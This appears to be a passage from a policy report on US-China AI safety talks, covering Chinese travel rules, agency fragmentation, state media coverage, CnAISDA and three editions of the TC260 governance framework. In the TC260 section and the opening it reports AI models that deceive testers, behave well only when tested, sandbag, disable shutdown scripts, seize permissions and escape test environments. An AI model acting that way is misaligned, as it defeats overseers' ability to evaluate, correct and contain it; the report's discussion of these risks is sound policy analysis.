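The travel restrictions are partly meant to protect secrets, but there is much less evidence about what Chinese experts are allowed to say once they reach a meeting. Suppose a safety researcher from a Chinese company tells Americans in Dubai that the company's unreleased model behaves well only when it recognises a test. A Chinese official might treat this useful warning as an illegal transfer of technology. Song and Guan expect the exit regulation to overlap with the rules on export controls, technology trade and data in some cross-border projects. China's draft controls on AI exports, published a month after the regulation took effect, could make it even harder to tell a permitted warning from an illegal transfer.

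There is no known case of officials punishing a researcher for such a warning. But cautious researchers may still keep quiet, especially if a mistake could lead to an indefinite ban.

Chinese participants do talk about military AI. Sun has proposed red lines for AI in nuclear command, and Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao have discussed how both countries might use AI in war. But Chinese scholars are much less forthcoming about the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) own systems. Officials are cautious too. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention the understanding on military AI that Bessent described.

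In May Xiao suggested exploring confidence-building measures on military AI, but her September article contains no such proposal. She may have dropped it under pressure or because she wanted a smaller agenda for the new official dialogue. The omission is weak evidence for either explanation.

The two militaries have a separate channel, a working group on crisis communication. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the group met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. The article does not mention AI, but the Pentagon gave few details, so the officers may have discussed it. Either way, a Chinese delegate to the civilian AI talks has good reason to leave military questions to the officers.

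### Which agency can promise what

Even a delegate who is free to speak may be unable to make commitments on anyone's behalf. No Chinese agency combines the ability to test frontier models with authority over national security and responsibility for diplomacy, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The table draws on the paper's map of the Chinese system.

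| Chinese body | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Experience of international talks on AI | Technical staff and authority over other ministries |
| Commerce Ministry | Export controls and the trade talks | The final say in sensitive cases, where the planning agency can step in |
| Cyberspace Administration | Registration and security assessments of AI services | Authority over industrial policy and the military |
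| State planning agency | Influence over data centres and investment | Specialist knowledge of frontier models |
| Ministries of state security and public security | Intelligence and police powers | A visible role in AI diplomacy |
| PLA | Control of military AI | A place in the civilian chain of command |
| Institutions in CnAISDA | Some testing of models | Authority to regulate or negotiate |

Responsibility for AI is also divided among China's top officials. He Lifeng, who led the New York session, oversees trade and finance. Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology, and Zhang Guoqing, another vice premier, oversees industry. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission above the Cyberspace Administration. Asia Society argues that Xi has deliberately balanced these portfolios instead of putting one official in charge of AI.

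If American negotiators asked China to report any runaway AI agent within six hours, He Lifeng's team might like the idea. But the Cyberspace Administration or the industry ministry would probably have to order companies to report, the police would want to investigate, and the Ministry of State Security would want to decide what foreigners could hear. A Chinese delegate who promised to "take the question back to Beijing" might be stalling, or might have no other way to get an answer.

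Bessent's plan to compare ways of testing models raises a similar problem. The obvious American participant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests leading companies' models. CnAISDA does no testing of its own, although some of its members do. China could send the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Zeng Yi's institute, but neither could promise that a regulator would act on the results.

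Asia Society argues that fragmentation among Chinese agencies limits the talks even when both governments want them to succeed. The map of formal responsibilities is good evidence that a lone delegate can promise little, but weaker evidence that Beijing as a whole can't act, because Xi can order the agencies to agree. The commerce ministry moved quickly in October, when it published draft controls on AI exports and started registering exports the same day. Fragmentation can therefore explain why a Chinese team needs weeks to answer a question, but it would not be a good reason for taking more than a year.

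### Xiao Qian's three texts

In May and early September 2026, Xiao published articles supporting AI talks with the United States. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, a *Global Times* article cited her as saying that Amodei wanted to protect his company's advantage over Chinese competitors. Someone who read only the May and *Global Times* articles might think that she had changed sides, or that someone had told her to.

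Xiao's earlier articles make a change of mind unlikely. In May she objected to Washington's "technological containment", and on 3 September she criticised both American sanctions and Beijing's lack of an agenda. She could want the two governments to discuss AI risks and still think that an American executive was trying to hold back his competitors. The *Global Times* article does not report her as opposing talks or dismissing the dangers of AI.

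The newspaper may still have reported Xiao's views selectively. Its article, which People's Daily Online republished, quotes the commentators Xiang Ligang and Liu Shaoshan directly but only paraphrases her. In the paraphrase, she says Amodei's remarks reflected "multiple considerations, including commercial ones", but the article specifies only the commercial ones. She may also have said that he was sincerely worried about safety, or that he was serving Washington's strategy, but readers can't tell without her full answers.

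Paraphrase can make different speakers sound alike. A News, relying on Xinhua, reported that at the November political dialogue Liu Haixing called for "stable, sound and sustainable" relations and the Americans urged "long-term, stable and sound development". The second phrase sounds much more like a Chinese readout than an American delegation, though the Americans may have used those words.

Pressure is the hardest explanation of Xiao's remarks to test. She evidently thinks it is a real problem for people in her position, since she wrote in her September article that experts need to meet without fear of political, regulatory or reputational consequences. She may also have found it awkward to refuse a state newspaper's request for comment. But someone under close control would have been unlikely to criticise Beijing in print ten days before the interview, and the texts contain no direct evidence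 that anyone dictated them. The best explanation for the substance of her remarks is that she believed them, though the newspaper may have quoted her selectively, which would explain why they sound narrower than her articles.

### The Global Times and the summits

The *Global Times* changed its tone between mid-September and the meetings that followed. On 14 September it counted 12 mentions of China in Amodei's essay and published the charge that his argument was "hostile". Two days later, Qi presented the American debate about slowing down as a shared effort to contain China.

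On 24 September, while Xi was in Washington, Global Times relayed the commerce ministry's statement on the New York session and criticised nobody. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, it led with Xi's wish to keep relations on course and included his call for both countries to guard against AI risks. The United States had issued a new chip rule three days earlier, but Global Times's coverage criticised it only briefly and mildly. China Daily, another state newspaper, took a similar line during the Washington visit in *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

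A state newspaper has little freedom to spoil a leaders' meeting, and these articles suggest that its coverage of summits follows diplomacy. They don't show that nationalist commentary in general does. The attacks on Amodei appeared less than two weeks before Xi's visit, when an editor who cared only about good relations would have toned them down. In June, a month after Trump and Xi agreed to start the dialogue, People's Daily (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry. In October, after the Washington summit, the *Global Times* published a Chinese expert's rebuttal of OpenAI's warning about Chinese models.

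The choice of target explains the pattern better. State media criticised American companies and particular American policies before and after the summits, but treated talks between the two governments with more respect. Even Qi's article ended with a call for coordination from a trade researcher, Zhou Mi, and a conciliatory statement from the Foreign Ministry.

This comparison rests on only a few articles about different events. A fairer test would compare the newspaper's coverage of Amodei's September essay with its coverage of his November sequel, which he published after the two governments had agreed to an incident channel.

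### What outsiders cannot see

A Chinese scholar's published articles omit any passages that an editor removed and any arguments that the scholar decided not to make. They are therefore good evidence of what the scholar is willing to defend openly, but not of the full range of the scholar's views.

Participants in Track II meetings can be more candid because they speak off the record. American and Chinese experts held one such meeting on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates and records what both sides accepted, but not who objected or what they gave up to reach agreement. Attendees sometimes describe these meetings without naming anyone, as Geopolitechs does, but even they cannot tell whether a Chinese colleague is offering a personal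 opinion or one that an official approved beforehand.

Outsiders cannot see internal reports. A professor who repeats the leadership's phrases in *China Daily* might have told the State Council the same week that its policy was failing. Another might write bold articles for foreigners but send cautious advice to Beijing. Foreigners also don't know which questions officials ask their advisers, or what Chinese participants tell the authorities after a meeting abroad. They therefore can't conclude from a scholar's public silence on a subject that nobody in Beijing has raised it.

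### American limits

The United States also restricts Chinese participants. It left China out of the San Francisco meeting in 2024, and in 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. The academy is one of the few Chinese institutions building expertise in evaluating models, and Asia Society expects the listing to make it awkward for the academy to take part in talks.

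Asia Society also writes that American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety experts, even at international meetings both attended. This weakens the American complaint that China sent too few specialists to Geneva, although it doesn't excuse China's choice. The White House removed CAISI's new director after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. A Chinese laboratory would then have had few new American results to compare with its own.

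According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, Chinese officials also tried and failed to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Washington had good reason to keep a powerful hacking tool from a rival, but Chinese experts must now discuss the model, which helped restart the talks, without being able to test the claims about it.

Researchers also fear that attending these meetings might make future travel harder, according to Xiao, who did not specify whether she meant an American visa refusal or a Chinese travel restriction. Chinese researchers do not need an American visa to attend a meeting in Dubai, but those on Beijing's list would still need permission to leave China.

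## Whether Chinese experts have changed policy

The Chinese experts who favour talking to Washington also advise their own government, mostly in reports and meetings that outsiders never see. If they have influenced its decisions, there should still be public signs of it, such as an institution they asked for, a phrase they used first or a new duty on companies. Their clearest success is CnAISDA, an institution that Fu Ying, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi helped to build.

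### CnAISDA, a safety institute that does no testing

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came from abroad. In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, which China attended, Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety. At a Beijing conference the following June, several Chinese panellists said they would like one too, according to Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people about what happened next. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and some put up websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA launched in Paris five months later.

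According to AI Frontiers, Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, and an official from the state planning agency publicly confirmed this. The support doesn't seem to have included money. In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people.

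Singer and colleagues explain the loose structure partly by the competition between the groups. A network let the government recognise all of them without favouring one. It also let China join international discussions without imposing safety tests on companies that the leadership was counting on for growth. Some members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, already tested models, but CnAISDA gave them no new authority over developers. At the time, China lacked a body that foreign institutes would recognise as their counterpart, and a network with well-known names was enough to fill that role.

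The founding document is also less demanding in Chinese. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version proposes only to give early warning (进行预警) of such systems and doesn't mention thresholds. Without thresholds, it might be unclear when a developer should act.

The experts persuaded the government to back an institution whose founding text mentions existential risks, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. But the government gave up very little. Singer and colleagues think the experts' concern is genuine and the government mainly wanted to take part in global discussions.

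In September 2025, Geopolitechs predicted that WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. China's leaders have promoted WAICO much more since then. But WAICO brings governments together mainly to spread the use of AI, so it is a poor substitute for a network of institutes that could compare tests.

### Three editions of the TC260 framework

TC260 has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In the first edition, it said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In the second, it added that AI's intelligence might suddenly "leap", and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. It also proposed practical measures, including "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme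 situations, Sheehan and Singer found.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes part of this danger as already present. Its preface says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, or repeatedly making itself better, and raises the possibility that the technology could advance beyond people's ability to predict and control it. The flaws it lists in existing models include taking permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers and refusing instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, or deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of test environments and attacked real systems, which seems to describe the Hugging Face incident, although it names no company.

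The framework's treatment of biological weapons also became more specific. The first edition warned that AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. The second explained that models learn some of the basic science from their training data and can get more from tools that let them look up documents. Extremists might then "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" such weapons, according to the framework as quoted by China Daily. It proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data. In the third edition, TC260 calls for research into agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Four days before that edition's release, Concordia AI had reported that China's AI regulator was flagging biological risks.

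Some of this wording resembles earlier statements by experts. Xue chaired the committee whose 2021 ethical norms said that AI should always remain under human control, and the third edition uses nearly the same words. In March 2024, six months before the first edition warned of AI that copies itself, Yao and foreign scientists proposed a red line against unapproved self-copying. The drafters may have taken the idea from them, or both groups may have taken it from foreign research.

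The experts were also early to discuss misuse by small groups. A March 2026 CISS report, with chapters by Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, examined how terrorists and criminals might use advanced models. Anthropic did not disclose Mythos until April, so the report can't have been a reaction to it. Later in April, Yao, Zhang Yaqin and foreign scientists warned in London that groups with limited skills might master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) (roughly, "preventing widespread harm from AI-driven attacks"). The third edition makes a similar point about attackers who can now give a model orders in ordinary language, but by September that point could have come from reading about Mythos.

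The third edition most closely matches work by TC260 itself. The committee had earlier published a 90-page report on AI agents that sorted their risks by perception, planning, memory and action, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The third edition's section on agents covers planning, memory and the use of tools, along with identity and permissions. The drafters therefore seem to have relied at least partly on the committee's own specialists.

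Wording has also passed between the framework and Xi. Since 2025 the framework has separated "inherent" risks (内生), which come from the technology itself, from "derivative" ones (衍生). Xi used the same two Chinese terms in Shanghai in July 2026. The regulator's framework is the obvious source, though his speechwriters could have found them elsewhere. In the other direction, the third edition's principle on loss of control repeats Xi's list of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These exchanges are easier to document than any influence by the scholars who write about dialogue with Washington.

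The regulator guided the drafting, and two of its own institutes were among the drafters, according to the official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Universities and companies also took part, but the third edition reflects more than experts' fears of an accident, since it lists other countries' export controls among AI's inherent safety risks because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. An official who shares Xiao's worries and one who mainly resents Washington could both find support in it.

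The law scholar Wen Yuheng told state television in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) (roughly, "AI safety governance, upgraded again!") that the framework is not binding, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Four months after the framework's first edition, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and those on labelling AI-generated content later took effect. In May 2026 the regulator and two other agencies told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that China has also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety. If that standard requires tests for loss of control, it will turn an idea that experts were discussing years ago into a legal duty.

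Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the institutes that helped to draft the framework, said that models' safeguards still urgently needed regular professional testing, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026; roughly, "what version 3.0 of the framework focuses on").

### Zheng Nanning and the Politburo

Zheng Nanning had a better chance to influence China's leaders than almost any other Chinese scientist. He lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, at the session where Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In July he warned publicly that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself. A year later Xi spoke of loss of control, and two months after that TC260 mentioned self-improvement in the preface to its framework.

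Zheng's lecture is not public, so it is unclear whether he persuaded them or even mentioned self-improvement. Self-improvement does not appear in the official summary of Xi's speech. Xi's three tasks could have come from Zheng, from officials who prepared the session or from the methods the government already used for floods and epidemics.

The leadership was also interested in AI safety before Zheng spoke. The Third Plenum had called for AI oversight nine months earlier, and Yao and his foreign colleagues had proposed a red line on self-improvement a few months before that. Leaders who already worried about AI may have wanted to hear from someone with similar views. Zheng may also have felt freer to give a public warning after Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks, in which case the leadership influenced him.

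A lecture to the Politburo gives an expert access and prestige, but it doesn't guarantee that the leaders will adopt the expert's concerns. Gao Wen lectured the Politburo in 2018 and co-wrote a paper in 2021 about the catastrophic danger of self-improving AI, yet Xi did not publicly name loss of control as an AI risk until 2026.

### What the timing suggests

New models, diplomacy and the regulators' own interests could each explain the change in policy, even if experts had little influence. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were true.

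| Explanation | Expected timing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert influence | New wording appears some time after experts propose it, even without an accident | Self-copying entered the framework in 2024, six months after the scientists' red lines |
| New capabilities | Policy changes soon after new models or accidents, on the same subjects | The 2025 edition said more about open models after DeepSeek's success; the 2026 edition covered agents that escape tests |
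| Summit diplomacy | Concern rises before leaders meet and fades when talks stall | The Foreign Ministry cited the third edition about a week before Xi's Washington visit, but the second had expanded on loss of control while talks were stalled |
| Regulators' interests | Texts appear on a regular schedule and give the same agencies more work | All three editions came out during the regulator's cybersecurity week |

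Diplomacy explains the publicity around TC260's framework better than it explains the content. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry mentioned the third edition the day after its release, when reporters asked about American warnings. The summit made the framework more useful to Guo, but TC260 would almost certainly have published a third edition in September even without the summit.

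The regulators' interests explain the date and perhaps why there is a new edition every year, since Geopolitechs sees the updates as a way for the Cyberspace Administration to keep its influence. New capabilities are a much better explanation than these interests for why an agency known for censorship would write about models that deceive their testers. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that official views had changed largely in response to the technology, but also because groups within China had raised these issues and got some attention from the leadership.

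Experts probably influence policy most before an accident. The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 described AI that might copy itself and seek power, before there had been any incident like the one at Hugging Face. The idea must have come from people who took it seriously, and Yao and Zeng were among the most prominent in China. After the accidents of 2026, officials had their own reasons to worry.

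This influence is still modest. One sentence about a remote danger is easy to add to a long list of risks, and no one has to do anything about it until a regulator decides to act on it.

### The missing law and the companies' promises

In September 2025 Geopolitechs judged that many academic discussions "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". The government had become more cautious about new rules, although scholars were still debating them intensely. The 2026 rules for AI agents weaken this judgement a little, but they came from ministries and are not evidence that scholars' debates had become more influential.

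China's lack of a general AI law supports the judgement better, because scholars have written complete drafts of one. According to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led work on a model law that would create a dedicated AI regulator, place special duties on the makers of foundation models and require licences for high-risk activities. Another proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, would also apply to AI activities abroad that might affect China's national security, which could include the work of American laboratories.

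The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft. *AI Safety in China #21* found no sign of a rush in 2025. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research on broader legislation. Existing agencies may not welcome the scholars' plans, since a dedicated regulator would probably take some of their powers. Dangerous models could also be controlled without a general law, and a compulsory standard for agents could affect developers sooner.

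China's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, focused on current harms rather than frontier risks, according to the same newsletter.

Companies have made promises closer to what the experts want. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers pledged to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which they would act to reduce a risk. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined around the Paris summit in February 2025. According to AI Frontiers, the three had still not fulfilled the pledge later that year, and compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

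Many more companies signed the domestic pledge of December 2024. They renewed it in July 2025 under CnAISDA's name, without DeepSeek and with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. This gave CnAISDA a small role within China, although it had no power to check whether the companies kept the pledge.

Some companies did more in 2026. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for safety work, and Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department. Z.ai's early signature in Seoul suggests it was already more receptive to experts' warnings than its competitors were, but the new model's hacking ability was a more immediate reason for the delay.
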